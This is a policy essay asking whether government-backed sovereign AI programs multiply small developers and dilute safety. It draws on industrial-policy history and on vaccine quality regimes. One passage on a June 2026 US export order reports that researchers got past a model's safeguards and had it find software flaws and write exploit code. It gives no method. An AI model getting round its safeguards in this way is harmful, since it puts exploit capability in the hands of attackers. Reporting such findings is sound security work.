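# Do Sovereign AI Programs Multiply Under-Resourced Developers and Dilute Safety?

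## What sovereign AI programs are and why safety is in question

A sovereign AI program is a government-backed effort to build national AI infrastructure, datasets or models and so reduce dependence on foreign suppliers, most of which are American and most of the rest Chinese. The United States has 75 percent of the world's AI computing power and China has 15 percent, according to CSET, a technology-policy center at Georgetown University. Firms in the two countries have also built nearly all the top-ranked general-purpose models.

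Definitions of sovereign AI vary in strictness. Tanner, Kerry and colleagues (2026), in *Is AI Sovereignty Possible?*, describe a spectrum of strategies for giving a country more control over its own AI, and they think complete self-sufficiency is out of reach for almost every country. The Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, uses a narrower definition in *The Rise of Sovereign AI*, an index it updates as new projects appear. The index includes only projects with material public investment and an explicit tie to national strategic interests. This definition is better suited to a question about subsidies, because a strategy paper without a budget creates no developers. By mid-2026, CNAS's *Sovereign AI’s Second Wave Is Coming Into View* (2026) put the total at 184 projects in 67 countries.

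These projects fall into three layers:

- Computing infrastructure means data centers, supercomputers and schemes that give researchers and companies time on them. Germany's JUPITER supercomputer is one example.
- Models are the trained systems themselves, such as Switzerland's language model Apertus.
- Data projects assemble national training datasets or platforms for sharing them, as India's AIKosha does.

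More than half of the projects are infrastructure, and very few countries work on all three layers at once. Owning a layer doesn't end a country's dependence on foreign suppliers. A government that builds a national data center to avoid American cloud companies can still depend on American chips. Nvidia, the American chip designer, supplies the processors for 45 percent of the infrastructure projects that CNAS tracks.

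### Building, adapting or renting a model

A country that wants a capable model can train one from scratch, adapt someone else's, or pay for access to a model hosted abroad. This choice determines who has to do the safety work.

A from-scratch model is trained without starting from another developer's weights, the numbers that a model learns in training and that shape its outputs. South Korea took this route with A.X K1, which a consortium led by the telecoms company SK Telecom trained for a government program. The model has 519 billion weights, or parameters, and its main training run used between 1,024 and 1,536 Nvidia processors for about 73 days. That is a large project by national standards, but A.X K1 is still well short of the frontier, the most capable general-purpose models at a given time. CNAS judges that every from-scratch sovereign model lags far behind the frontier. Some are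 still useful, though. The Swiss canton of Ticino adapted Apertus to translate confidential documents, and the adapted model did this better than one of Meta's Llama models.

Adapting an existing model is cheaper. The developer starts with an open-weight model, which anyone can download, run and alter, and trains it further on new data (fine-tuning) to suit a language, field or task. Taiwan built TAIDE, the Trustworthy AI Dialogue Engine, by training Llama further on Taiwanese government and media data. *Sovereign AI in a Hybrid World* (Chavez, 2024) puts the project's budget at $7.4 million. Programs can also switch between the two routes. Singapore trained the first version of SEA-LION, its family of models for Southeast Asian languages, from scratch, then built the second on Llama and the third on Google's Gemma. Whether Singapore still counts as a "new developer" depends on whether the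 term includes programs that adapt other developers' models.

When a customer rents a model, the weights stay on the foreign company's servers and the customer sends requests over the internet. The European Union was about to rent this way in early June 2026, when Anthropic, the American developer of the Claude models, offered it access to Mythos, a model unusually good at finding and exploiting software flaws. The EU lost that access within days.

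A company that rents out a model also runs its safeguards, which are the training and filters meant to stop the model from helping with harmful requests or acting harmfully. The company can watch for misuse and withdraw the service. Once a government or university has a copy of the weights, nobody abroad can switch off that copy or ensure its safeguards stay in place. A developer that starts from scratch has to build its own safeguards.

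### Why governments want their own

Fear of being cut off from foreign AI motivated sovereign AI programs before the events of 2026. Chavez found this motive in the documentation of Japan's Fugaku language model, whose developers wanted to do without foreign technology. Australia's national science agency had warned that foreign models might become too expensive or inaccessible, or change abruptly. CNAS says the same fear is why more countries now train models from scratch, despite the cost.

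Economic ambition is at least as common. A review of national strategies by Chatham House, a London policy institute, found that Vietnam aims to be among Southeast Asia's top four countries in AI research and applications by 2030, and that Japan hopes AI will make up for its shrinking workforce. Some governments go further and back a national champion, a domestic firm chosen to represent the country in an industry. France and Germany supported the 2023 financing rounds of Mistral and Aleph Alpha and gave both companies political help.

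A model's mistakes can show why language and culture are serious motives for sovereign AI. In 2023 Taiwan's national academy, Academia Sinica, released a trial version of a model for traditional Chinese text. When asked for the date of National Day, it answered October 1, which is China's. The developers blamed unexpected uses and the tendency of such models to make things up. Chavez thinks training data from China probably made the problem worse.

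Governments worry that relying on foreign AI exposes them to spying and sabotage. A military that analyzes its data on a foreign company's servers may leak intelligence to that company's government, and a power grid that runs on foreign AI gives an adversary a way to disrupt it. Even allies of the United States worry about its CLOUD Act of 2018, which lets American authorities compel American companies to hand over data stored abroad.

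Fear of AI itself is largely missing from this list. In *AI Sovereignty, Diffusion, and Risk*, Stanford's Program on Geopolitics, Technology, and Governance reported finding at a June 2026 workshop that debates over sovereignty rarely center on shared catastrophic threats. Governments mostly start these programs for other reasons, and any effects on safety, good or bad, are incidental.

### The June 2026 order

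Safety measures can also have the side effect of strengthening the case for sovereignty. In June 2026 the US government restricted two American models on security grounds, and much of the world took this as a lesson about the risks of depending on American AI.

In April, Anthropic released Mythos Preview, an early version of its model, only to Project Glasswing, a group of companies and agencies that used it to find and repair flaws in software. On June 9, it released two successors built on the same model. It offered Fable 5 to the general public with strong safeguards, and Mythos 5, which had fewer safeguards, only to a small number of Glasswing partners.

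On June 12, US Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick sent Anthropic a letter requiring a government license before the company could give Fable 5 or Mythos 5 to any foreign national anywhere in the world. He threatened criminal and civil penalties for violations, as News Times' *Lutnick’s letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026) reported from a copy that Bloomberg had seen. The rule also covered Anthropic's own foreign employees. The requirement was legally new. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) notes that the department had long told industry that using cloud software remotely, with no transfer of the technology, was not an export.

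The order did not bar Americans, but Anthropic had no reliable way to check nationality in real time, so it disabled both models for every customer. It announced this the same day in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026).

A report by researchers at Amazon had alarmed the government. The researchers had found a way around Fable 5's safeguards and got the model to identify several software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit the flaw. Anthropic and the administration disagreed about how much this mattered. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that weaker models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, could find the same vulnerabilities. The administration complained that Anthropic had not taken Amazon's concerns seriously, according to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited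 return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026).

Two weeks later, on June 26, Lutnick sent a second letter that dropped the license requirement for Mythos 5, but only for the organizations on an attached list, their foreign employees, and Anthropic's foreign employees. More than 100 American companies and federal agencies regained access to the model this way (Bove, 2026, *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*). Lutnick reserved the right to change the list at any time. Fable 5 stayed under the original order.

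The government lifted the controls on both models on June 30, and Anthropic restored Fable 5 to users worldwide on July 1. Anthropic announced on June 30 that it had restored Mythos 5 to a set of American organizations and was still working with the government on access for international partners.

Press accounts conflict over who lost access to which model, mainly because three models have similar names. The Next Web's *Early users of Anthropic’s Mythos still have access after US order* reported that Cisco and the security firm Dragos never lost Mythos, which seems to contradict a worldwide shutdown, but the model they kept was the older Mythos Preview. The June 12 letter named only Fable 5 and Mythos 5, and Anthropic said that day that access to all its other models would continue. It is less clear what the EU's cybersecurity agency, ENISA, lost. Heise's *Anthropic's AI Mythos* lists it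 among the Glasswing participants that lost access, whereas The Next Web describes an invitation that fell through. Europe probably lost promised access rather than a tool it was already using.

Although the shutdown lasted less than three weeks, *Sovereign by necessity?* (Woodward and Rogoyski, 2026) treats it as the moment when dependence on foreign models went from a theoretical risk to a demonstrated one. Participants in the Stanford workshop, which met while both models were still off, said the international reaction centered much more on an American "kill switch" than on what the models could do. The shutdown also directly hindered safety work. As Chatham House's *The US government’s latest U-turn on Anthropic’s Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026) points out, a ban on foreigners also shuts out other countries' AI safety institutes. Britain's had helped test Fable 5's safeguards before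 the launch.

The boom in sovereign AI was under way before the order. CNAS counted 51 new projects in the second half of 2025, more than in the half-year that ended with the shutdown. After the order, governments that were already building had a better argument for doing so.

### From subsidy to danger in five links

The worry that sovereign AI programs will multiply under-resourced developers comes from the history of industrial policy. Import substitution policies replace imported goods with domestic production, usually through tariffs, quotas or subsidies. They often left countries with many small, high-cost manufacturers, such as carmakers.

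Tanner and colleagues see a similar risk in AI, where the language of sovereignty can disguise protectionism and public investment that duplicates what already exists. They are mainly concerned about waste. Showing that this waste leads to danger takes a longer argument with five steps.

1. National programs create more AI developers. A program that only buys computers, or that pays a company already in business, may create none.
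2. The new developers are small. They operate below the minimum efficient scale, the smallest output at which a producer's average cost stops falling appreciably. A government could avoid this by backing one large developer, or by sharing one with its neighbors.
3. Small developers do less safety work, because they lack safety capacity: the staff, money, computing power and know-how for testing, safeguarding and securing their models. This link fails if the work turns out to be cheap or if small developers can borrow it from others.
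4. Their models spread dangerous capabilities to more actors, which is what proliferation means in this field, or they escape testing. Evaluation coverage, the share of released models (or of the risk they carry) that competent independent testers examine, could fall simply because there are more models. Some may also sit below a compute threshold, the amount of training computation above which a law or code places extra duties on a developer. But a weak model can go untested and still have nothing dangerous to spread.
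5. Shared safety norms weaken, as more governments acquire a developer of their own to protect. Alternatively, governments that build models may come to take the risks more seriously.

Each link needs its own evidence, because any of them can fail while others hold. Even if national programs produce dozens of tiny developers with poor safety practices, they may do little harm if all their models trail years behind the frontier. International norms could weaken even if the programs produce hardly any developers, because a government can reject foreign safety rules in the name of sovereignty without training a model.

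There is also a serious case that national programs make AI safer. Chatham House argues that technical expertise in selected areas of frontier AI helps middle powers (advanced or large economies other than the United States and China) understand both what the technology can do and where it is dangerous. India's national AI program directly funds safety frameworks alongside computing power and datasets, and the makers of Apertus designed it to be as open to outside audit as possible. Chavez adds that a country with its own model can enter international negotiations as a developer with something at stake, where it might otherwise have been an observer.

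Relying on a few firms, and on the government that controls them, is also dangerous. For nearly three weeks in June, a letter from one cabinet secretary determined who in the world could use two of the most capable models. Anton Leicht, a fellow at the Carnegie Endowment, argues in *Anton Leicht on how middle powers avoid losing everything* that countries without their own frontier models will bear all the risks as AI spreads through their societies and get few of the benefits. However, he wants middle powers to build such models together, and one joint developer with the resources to reach the frontier would be very different from dozens of small national ones.

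## Why import substitution produced many small manufacturers, and where it did not

Many Latin American governments relied mainly on import substitution for growth in the 1950s and 1960s, and countries from India to New Zealand followed similar policies. Cars are the best-documented case. A carmaker pays for design, tooling and machines before it sells anything, and these costs per car fall as it makes more cars. Most of the countries that tried to build a car industry bought few cars. AI developers also spend heavily on training a model before anyone can use it, so the history of these car industries is a reasonable guide to what can happen when many countries each want their own AI industry.

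### How a tariff makes room for small firms

Suppose every carmaker in a country pays a fixed cost F each year, whatever its output, and a further cost c for each car. A firm that makes q cars has an average cost of c + F/q, which falls as output grows. Imported cars cost p at the border. A tariff t raises their price to p(1 + t), and local firms can charge up to that price before buyers switch to imports. If a firm can make a profit at that price, others have a reason to enter. Each entrant takes sales from the rest, so output per firm falls and average cost rises, until

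c + F/q = p(1 + t).

Solving for q gives the smallest output at which a firm can survive:

q = F / (p(1 + t) − c).

A higher tariff raises a domestic manufacturer's margin on each unit, so a smaller firm can break even. In an illustrative case, a carmaker has fixed costs of $140 million a year and spends a further $1,000 on each car, imported cars sell for $1,500, and the country buys 280,000 cars a year.

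| Tariff | Price of a car | Smallest viable output | Firms the market can hold |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | $1,500 | 280,000 | 1 |
| 33 percent | $2,000 | 140,000 | 2 |
| 100 percent | $3,000 | 70,000 | 4 |

With a 100 percent tariff, buyers pay $840 million for cars that would have cost $420 million. The four firms spend the entire difference on three extra sets of tooling, so none of them profits from it.

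The example assumes that people still buy 280,000 cars a year after the price doubles, though in practice they would buy fewer. If sales fell by half, only two firms would survive, but each would still make 70,000 cars. Because the tariff sets each firm's size, the number of firms depends on demand. A country that buys only 70,000 cars a year would have one carmaker with the tariff and none without it.

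A subsidy can also keep small manufacturers in business. If the government in the example charged no tariff but gave each carmaker $105 million a year, a firm could survive on 70,000 cars. Four such firms would cost the treasury $420 million, the same amount the tariff costs buyers. But a tariff protects anyone who builds a factory, whereas a government decides how many subsidies to grant. This difference matters for AI because governments mostly offer money and computing time. Whether any AI policy works like a tariff is a separate question.

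### Why too many firms enter

In the example, no firm tries to undercut the others. If one did, it could win their customers, spread its fixed cost over more cars and end up with the whole market. The model produces small firms only if something stops this.

Economists studied this puzzle mainly in Canada, a rich country with high tariffs and a much larger neighbor. The classic work, *The tariff and competition in Canada* (Eastman and Stykolt, 1967), found that a tariff and a small home market together keep firms below efficient scale, which economists now call the Eastman-Stykolt effect. One explanation was that Canadian firms colluded, openly or not, to hold prices just below the cost of imports. *Tariff-Limit Pricing, Relative Plant Scale, and the Eastman-Stykolt Hypothesis* (Muller and Rawana, 1990) showed that prices can settle at the level the tariff allows even without collusion, in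 a model where identical firms each choose their output taking the others' as given and new firms can enter freely. *Up Your Average Cost Curve* (Horstmann and Markusen, 1985) made inefficient entry a more general objection to protection. The profits that protection creates attract new firms, so each firm ends up smaller and has higher average costs.

Too many firms can enter a market even without a tariff. *Free entry and social inefficiency* (Mankiw and Whinston, 1986) compares the number of firms that enter with the number that would be best for society when competition doesn't push prices down to cost. It attributes the excess to "business stealing", which means that a new firm takes some of its sales from existing firms. If a new carmaker sells 50,000 cars a year, 40,000 of them to people who would otherwise have bought from an existing firm, the country gets only 10,000 more cars for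 the cost of a whole factory. But the carmaker counts all 50,000 sales when it decides whether to build the factory.

The excess can be large. In a standard case with a straight-line demand curve, Mankiw and Whinston find that seven firms enter when three would be best, and 26 enter when eight would be best. The waste is proportionally smaller, at about 8 percent of the market's potential benefits in the first case and 4 percent in the second. It is much greater when firms avoid competing on price altogether. A second firm then adds nothing to total output, and firms keep entering until set-up costs have used up all the profit. This is close to what happens behind the tariff in the example.

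Their result may not hold when products differ. A new firm then adds variety but can't charge buyers its full value, so free entry may bring too few firms. A fifth family sedan adds little variety, but a language model that handles Taiwanese documents well might add a lot.

Governments also encouraged many domestic firms to enter protected industries. Baer's *Import Substitution and Industrialization in Latin America* cites the economist Tibor Scitovsky's explanation that governments wanted these firms to replace the foreign competition that protection had removed. In industries with high fixed costs, this left each firm with too small a share of an already small market.

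### Latin America's carmakers

Argentina imported three-quarters of its vehicles until 1955. A decree of March 1959 gave carmakers strong reasons to build there and required them to use more Argentine parts each year. At first they could import about 40 percent of a vehicle's content. The average duty on those parts was 30 percent, compared with over 150 percent on a finished car. A company could therefore earn good profits early, before it had to make the most difficult parts locally.

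Time magazine reported in the early 1960s that Argentina had attracted 26 car companies in four years and that only 12 of them survived. The four biggest could together build 180,000 cars a year, though the country had bought 100,000 the year before. Venezuela had just banned imports of finished cars, and 11 producers were planning assembly plants for a market of 28,000.

*Automotive Industries in Developing Countries* (Baranson 1969), a World Bank study that drew on factory visits and manufacturers' cost data, gives the fullest account of the results. The table shows its figures for 1965. "Leading firms" are those that together made 80 to 90 percent of a country's vehicles, and a cost of 2.0 means a vehicle cost twice the world price to make.

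| Country | Leading firms | Vehicles per leading firm | Cost (world price = 1) | Imported content |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| West Germany | 4 | 649,000 | | |
| Japan | 8 | 211,000 | | |
| Spain | 3 | 60,000 | 1.3 | 19% |
| Brazil | 3 | 54,000 | 1.7 | 18% |
| Argentina | 6 | 28,000 | 2.6 | 31% |
| Mexico | 6 | 19,000 | 1.6 | 49% |
| India | 5 | 11,000 | 2.0 | 41% |
| Venezuela | 6 | 8,000 | 1.6 | 92% |

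These averages are too high for the smaller producers because they leave out the smallest firms. Argentina had 13 carmakers in all, building 68 models. Chile was the extreme case, with 22 firms that made 7,800 vehicles in 1964, or about 350 each. Many of Chile's plants were in Arica, a desert town 1,200 miles north of Santiago. In a report published by the Alicia Patterson Foundation, Diuguid (1966), a journalist on leave from *The Washington Post*, wrote of Arica that "too many companies assemble too few autos". He traced the plants to laws that let companies import car parts and machinery into Arica cheaply. The government wanted to develop the remote border region and had already tried measures such as a free port and a casino.

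Costs per vehicle stopped falling at about 120,000 vehicles a year for assembly, 240,000 for engines and 600,000 for stamped body panels. By these standards, even Brazil's leading firms were far too small. But the high costs in Baranson's table don't prove that size was the cause, because taxes explain part of the gap and official exchange rates distorted the comparison. A light truck made in Brazil cost 1.7 times as much as its American equivalent, but only 1.3 times as much after removing taxes from both figures. In Argentina, removing taxes reduced the ratio from 2.5 to 1.9. When India devalued its currency in 1966, the price of an Indian car fell almost immediately from 2.2 times the European price to 1.6 times. Baranson also warned that he couldn't fully separate the effect of small scale from the effects of inexperience and protected suppliers' high profits.

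The best evidence on scale comes from an Indian manufacturer's estimates of the cost of a car at different production volumes. At 3,000 cars a year, with nearly all parts made in India, the car would cost three times as much as in Europe. At 12,000 a year, it would cost twice as much. If the firm imported most of the parts, the car would cost about one and a half times the European price at either volume. So assembling cars on a small scale was only moderately expensive, and the large extra cost came from making the parts.

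According to investment figures from a European firm, a factory for 180,000 small cars a year cost $125 million, and one for 3,000 cost $25 million. Output was 60 times smaller, but the investment was only five times smaller. The fixed cost falls somewhat for a small producer, which can use simpler machines and keep old designs in production for longer, as Volkswagen did in Brazil. This makes small firms easier to start than the simple model implies, but leaves them with outdated designs and more manual work.

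Heavy trucks are a useful check because they can be made efficiently at much lower volumes. One Indian firm built 19,000 eight-ton trucks a year, compared with 30,000 for its European counterpart. Its export price was 23 percent above the European price before the devaluation and 6 percent below it afterward. India could make vehicles at competitive prices when its factories were close to the usual size.

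Fragmentation can also raise a firm's costs even when the firm itself hasn't shrunk. Baranson's truck figures for Argentina and Brazil come from one American company that made between 20,000 and 30,000 vehicles a year in each country, so its own volume can't explain why Argentina was so much more expensive. Much of the difference came from locally bought materials and parts, which cost 3.3 times the American price in Argentina and 2.6 times in Brazil. Each Argentine carmaker insisted on developing its own suppliers, so there could be half a dozen firms making radiators or batteries, all in small batches. The number of firms explains only part of the gap, because Brazil's producers had also been operating longer and had more time to pay off machinery and train suppliers.

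New Zealand shows that poverty alone does not explain why these countries struggled to make cars well. Its income per person was higher than that of any European country except Sweden, yet ten firms assembled 40 to 50 car models there for a market of about 70,000 vehicles. A locally assembled vehicle cost 60 percent more than an imported one, even though only 40 percent of its content was made in New Zealand. The government also made it hard for the strongest firm to grow by giving each company a foreign currency quota based on its past imports, which largely fixed market shares.

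### Canadian factories and Brazilian computers

Economists long blamed small factories and overly broad product ranges for Canada's lower productivity, but Baldwin and Gorecki point out that earlier studies had covered only a few industries, used incomplete data or made no comparison with another country. Their study, *The Impact of High Tariffs and Imperfect Market Structure on Plant Scale*, used data on 167 Canadian manufacturing industries in 1970 and 1979.

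The free trade agreement between Canada and the United States, which took effect in 1989, provided a better test of whether tariffs had kept Canadian factories small. If they had, removing them should have left fewer and larger factories. *Rationalization Effects of Tariff Reductions* (Head and Ries, 1999) found that American tariff cuts made Canadian plants larger, because they could sell more to the United States, while Canada's own tariff cuts made them smaller. The two effects roughly canceled out.

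Productivity improved anyway. Trefler (2004), in *The Long and Short of the Canada-U.S. Free Trade Agreement*, found that labor productivity rose 15 percent in the industries that lost the most Canadian protection, mainly because the least productive plants shrank or closed. Employment in those industries fell 12 percent. In the industries that gained most from American tariff cuts, productivity within plants rose 14 percent. Protection had therefore kept weak producers in business, a harm that average plant size doesn't measure. But the Canadian evidence doesn't fit well with the simple claim that tariffs produce small factories and removing them produces large ones.

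Canada raised its average tariff from about 14 percent in 1877 to 21 percent in 1880, and many small firms then closed or merged into more productive ones. *Production, Prices, Protection, and Productivity*, a study of Canadian cotton mills before the First World War, reports that the wider evidence on growth favors competition in the twentieth century but protection in the nineteenth. Economists still disagree about whether tariffs caused the nineteenth-century growth or coincided with it.

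Brazil's computer industry is a closer parallel to AI than cars or cotton, because the product changed so quickly. From the late 1970s until the early 1990s, Brazil reserved its market for small computers for Brazilian-owned firms. Luzio and Greenstein (1995), in *Measuring the Performance of a Protected Infant Industry*, tracked the prices of Brazilian microcomputers, adjusting for what each machine could do. Brazilian machines gave buyers much more computing for their money each year, but they never caught up with the best foreign machines, which were also improving rapidly.

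A late starter in steel can catch up because the cost it has to match changes slowly. In computers, that cost changed so quickly that a firm could learn fast for a decade and still be behind, and the delay hurt Brazilian businesses that needed computers.

### Japan, Sweden and South Korea

Japan protected its carmakers heavily. A Ford Mustang cost 3.2 times as much there as in the United States. Japan also had more carmakers than had survived in Argentina, with *Time* counting 14 in the early 1960s. Yet by 1965 Japan's eight leading firms averaged 211,000 vehicles each, and Toyota, the largest, made 478,000.

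Japan did not start with this advantage. In 1955, it made about 69,000 vehicles, slightly fewer than New Zealand assembled in 1965. An observer in 1955 could reasonably have counted Japan among the countries with too many small carmakers. Output then grew by 39 percent a year for a decade, and demand was sufficient for all eight leading firms to become large.

Japan's choice of vehicles is part of the explanation. The government discouraged private cars and favored trucks, and in 1965 Japan still built far more trucks and buses than passenger cars. Medium-sized trucks reach efficient scale at 20,000 to 40,000 a year, compared with 100,000 or more for standard cars, so a young firm could become competitive sooner. Japan also had skilled engineers and workers who could adapt production methods to small volumes. Baranson credits the country's many small parts makers with keeping costs down,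 and its manufacturers with taking quality control unusually seriously.

Sweden succeeded without a large home market or high tariffs. It made 204,000 vehicles in 1965 and exported 53 percent of them. Volvo alone made 130,000 cars, more than twice the average output of Brazil's leading firms. It kept costs down by designing parts itself and having suppliers make them on thin margins. Because Swedish buyers could easily choose foreign cars, Volvo and Saab had to compete abroad to survive.

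South Korea's best-known success is in steel. In 1969, the World Bank advised the country against building a large integrated steel mill. Korea had no iron ore of its own, little domestic demand and few skilled steelworkers, and its nearest large market, Japan, already had the world's most efficient producer. The US Export-Import Bank declined to lend to the project. Korea built the mill anyway, under the Pohang Iron and Steel Company (POSCO). By 1981, the World Bank described POSCO as the world's most efficient steel producer, and by 1985 its costs were below those of Japan's Nippon Steel.

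*Against Comparative Advantage*, an essay arguing for national AI models, uses this story to warn people who dismiss them. Its author once worked on the British government's Foundation Model Taskforce, which decided that a "BritGPT" would be a poor use of public money. Experts can indeed be wrong about what a country is able to learn, but POSCO is weak support for having many producers. Korea put its money into one very large mill, which avoided the problem that ruined most of Argentina's carmakers. POSCO is also a single case, and people remember it because it worked.

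*Manufacturing Revolutions* (Lane 2025) provides broader evidence from Korea, which promoted heavy and chemical industries, including steel, shipbuilding and machinery, with cheap credit and other help between 1973 and 1979. Lane compared these industries with the rest of Korean manufacturing before, during and after the program. The promoted industries grew faster and became more productive, their prices fell, and the gains lasted after the program ended. Industries that bought their products also benefited.

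This is much stronger evidence than a list of famous companies, because it includes every industry the government chose. But credit and workers that went to heavy industry could not go elsewhere, so some of the difference may reflect harm to the industries that Korea neglected. The study also tests the whole package, so it doesn't separate the effects of exports, cheap loans and the government's choice of firms.

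### What separated the successes from the failures

A growing home market wasn't enough by itself to make manufacturers large. Argentina's vehicle output rose by 35 percent a year between 1959 and 1965, nearly as fast as Japan's over its decade of expansion. But Argentina started from a smaller base, and its growth ended sooner because the country ran short of foreign currency. The new factories still needed imported parts, and their cost, including profits and fees sent abroad, rose from about $42 million in 1959 to $126 million in 1965. In early 1966, the government ordered carmakers to cut production. Japan's market kept growing until even its middle-ranked carmakers were large.

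Exports can substitute for a large home market, as they did for Sweden and Canada. Under a 1965 agreement with the United States, American carmakers expanded production in Canada for the American market. Canada's exports of vehicles and parts to the United States rose from $76 million in 1964 to about $1.6 billion in 1967. Canadian factories no longer had to make small quantities of many products for the home market. Korea tied much of its support for firms to export performance, which gave the government a measure of success that firms couldn't easily fake.

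Exports don't explain everything. Japan sold only about 10 percent of its vehicles abroad in 1965, so its carmakers had become large mainly by selling to Japanese buyers. And countries that wanted to export often obstructed their own exports. In 1959, Volkswagen tried to send 300 cars from its Brazilian plant to the United States, but Brazilian customs officials stopped the shipment, objecting that Brazil's plants had not been set up for the convenience of American markets.

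Latin American governments knew a shared market would help, and they signed a regional free trade agreement in the early 1960s. Baranson calculated that the region could support no more than five efficient car complexes by 1975. He found that each government was eager to sell to its neighbors but reluctant to buy from them. For example, Ford wanted to exchange engines made in Argentina for parts made in Chile, but Chile had few parts to offer at a competitive price, and Argentina would let Ford drop existing suppliers only gradually. The likely result was two sets of suppliers for the same part and higher costs in both countries.

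Mergers are harder to judge. In the 1960s, competition left weaker carmakers in Britain and France unable to pay for new models, so they merged or sold out without a government forcing them to. Japan's trade ministry wanted to combine the country's carmakers into a few groups and largely failed, with no obvious harm to the industry. In Argentina, Kaiser's local company bought Siam Di Tella and Chrysler bought DKW, but these takeovers didn't make the market any larger. Merging firms before they waste money on separate factories would save more, but a government would have to limit entry from the start. Baranson thought it much easier to plan for fewer models and shared parts at the beginning than to impose them on an established industry.

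Letting losing firms fail is necessary but does not guarantee success. More than half of Argentina's 26 entrants disappeared within four years, which suggests the government was not endlessly rescuing them. But the 12 survivors still had to share 100,000 sales, or about 8,000 cars each. Argentina kept its tariff, so the next small firm could survive on the same high prices. Elsewhere the rules protected individual companies more directly. Once Mexico had licensed a local parts supplier, carmakers had to buy from it, whatever it charged. Owners and suppliers who depend on protection also have a strong reason to lobby for more of it.

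These cases suggest that the number of firms matters less than how much each can sell. Japan had eight large carmakers because it had enough buyers for eight. Sweden found enough buyers abroad, and Korea built one steel mill at an efficient scale. Argentina and Chile let companies keep entering long after there was any prospect of enough buyers for all of them. This explanation fits the record better than a rule that one producer is good and many are bad, but it rests on a few countries that differed in many other ways, including education, experience and access to foreign technology.

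All of this evidence is about cost, output and productivity. Baranson comes closest to safety when he discusses quality. He reports faulty spark plugs and ignition coils in Argentina, and says inspectors in some Indian factories rejected defective parts at three to four times the American rate. He gives no figures on crashes or injuries. Cost and efficiency don't establish how safe a car is, because a car that costs twice the world price may be no more dangerous than a cheap one, even if an efficient factory made the cheap one.

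## What happened to safety when countries built their own medicines, reactors and laboratories

In January 2014, Global NCAP, a British crash-testing charity, published results for five small cars sold in India, where the government had protected carmakers for decades. All five scored zero out of five stars for protecting adults in the front seats.

India did not yet require new models to pass a crash test, and all five companies sold their basic versions without airbags. Volkswagen soon made two airbags standard on its Polo, and a Polo with airbags earned four stars. By 2018 Tata, whose Nano had scored zero, was selling a car that had earned five stars. Small scale and a lack of foreign competition don't explain the original result. Maruti Suzuki, which made one of the five cars, was building more than a million cars a year, and the five included a Ford, a Hyundai and a Volkswagen.

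Five cars are too few to represent an industry, but they show why the possible causes of weak safety need separating. A manufacturer may be too small to afford safety work, its national regulator may be weak, or it may face no pressure from foreign competitors or inspectors. The worry about sovereign AI programs is mostly that their developers will be too small. Vaccines, medicines, laboratories and reactors help show how much size matters compared with the other two causes.

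### Smallpox vaccine from 52 countries

In 1967, the World Health Organization (WHO) began an intensified campaign to eradicate smallpox, which required vaccine that would survive tropical heat. WHO contacted 77 laboratories in 52 countries that made freeze-dried vaccine or planned to. In most countries, the laboratories could barely meet national needs, according to *Smallpox Vaccine and Vaccination in the Intensified Smallpox Eradication Programme*, a history of this part of the campaign.

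Any well-equipped laboratory could test a vaccine against WHO's standard. After four weeks at 37°C, a milliliter had to contain enough live virus to form 100 million pocks, or visible spots, on the membrane of a chick embryo. Of the 59 laboratories that replied, only 16 reported that their last three batches had all passed, and even these results came from the laboratories' own tests. Many laboratories judged a batch's strength by vaccinating ten children and counting how many reacted, or by scratching the vaccine into a rabbit's skin.

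WHO then had a Dutch public health institute test vaccine samples from 20 laboratories. The laboratories probably sent batches they expected to pass, but 22 of the 35 batches meant for the campaign failed, as did 25 of 39 experimental ones. Some of the failures came from industrialized countries. WHO concluded that at most 10 percent of the vaccine in use where smallpox was endemic met its standards. *Remarkable solutions to impossible problems*, a later account, says that fewer than 10 percent of the tested samples were acceptable, but that figure was the estimate for vaccine in use, and 36 percent of the tested samples passed.

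WHO had no authority over national vaccine makers, and its officials had thought they shouldn't interfere. Now they asked producers to send samples regularly to reference laboratories in the Netherlands and Canada. Experts from five countries, including the United States and the Soviet Union, wrote a production manual. They kept the old method of growing the virus in animal skin because producers in developing countries already knew it. Britain's Lister Institute, the leader in the technology, refused to let the experts visit in case they learned its trade secrets. But it let its head of vaccine production advise them, and the first draft of the manual drew mainly on Lister's methods.

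According to a firsthand account in Healio (2013), within five years every lot of vaccine in use met international standards, and developing countries made more than 80 percent of the vaccine.

A field with many small national producers can therefore reach a common standard quickly. Smallpox vaccine was an old product that cost one or two cents a dose, which helped. Some of the weakest laboratories may also have stopped production, which would have raised average quality without improving anyone's methods.

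### How vaccine makers qualified to export

Childhood vaccines were a harder test because they required more expensive factories. In the 1980s, many governments saw local production as a natural step toward self-sufficiency. The National Academies' *Trends in the Global Vaccine Situation* lists national pride and the wish for a cheap, secure supply among the reasons countries bought or made their own vaccines. Today's reasons for sovereign AI are similar.

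By the early 1990s, countries were making almost 60 percent of the world's combined diphtheria, tetanus and pertussis vaccine for their own use. The National Academies' *Vaccine Demand and Supply* cites an estimate that more than half of all vaccines produced worldwide did not meet WHO standards. Many countries had no functioning regulator. UNICEF, the UN children's agency and the largest buyer of vaccines for poor countries, bought none from manufacturers in developing countries in 1990.

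To sell a vaccine to UNICEF, a company had to have it prequalified by WHO. The company paid for WHO to evaluate its factory and its country's regulator, and for outside laboratories to test several lots of the vaccine. Inspectors returned periodically while the vaccine stayed on the approved list. Milstien, Costa and colleagues (2009) report that developing countries made 12 of the 50 prequalified vaccines in 1996 and 39 of 79 in 2008. By October 2019, a network of manufacturers from these countries had more than 70 prequalified vaccines, half of a much longer list, according to *Emerging vaccine manufacturers are innovating for the next decade*.

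Passing meant changing how a factory worked. In one case that Milstien and colleagues describe, bacterial toxin levels sometimes rose suddenly in the water used to make injections. Testing the water at the end of the process revealed the problem but not its source. The manufacturer traced it to plastic storage tanks that nobody could clean or sterilize, and had to redesign the whole water system.

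The successful manufacturers included state-affiliated ones in Brazil, Cuba and Indonesia and private ones in India. Milstien and colleagues partly credit their governments' determination to enforce manufacturing rules through national regulators. By 2006, WHO had accepted the regulators of six developing countries. Milstien and colleagues say that none could enforce the rules in 1996, but WHO didn't make formal assessment of regulators part of prequalification until 2002, so the real improvement may have been smaller.

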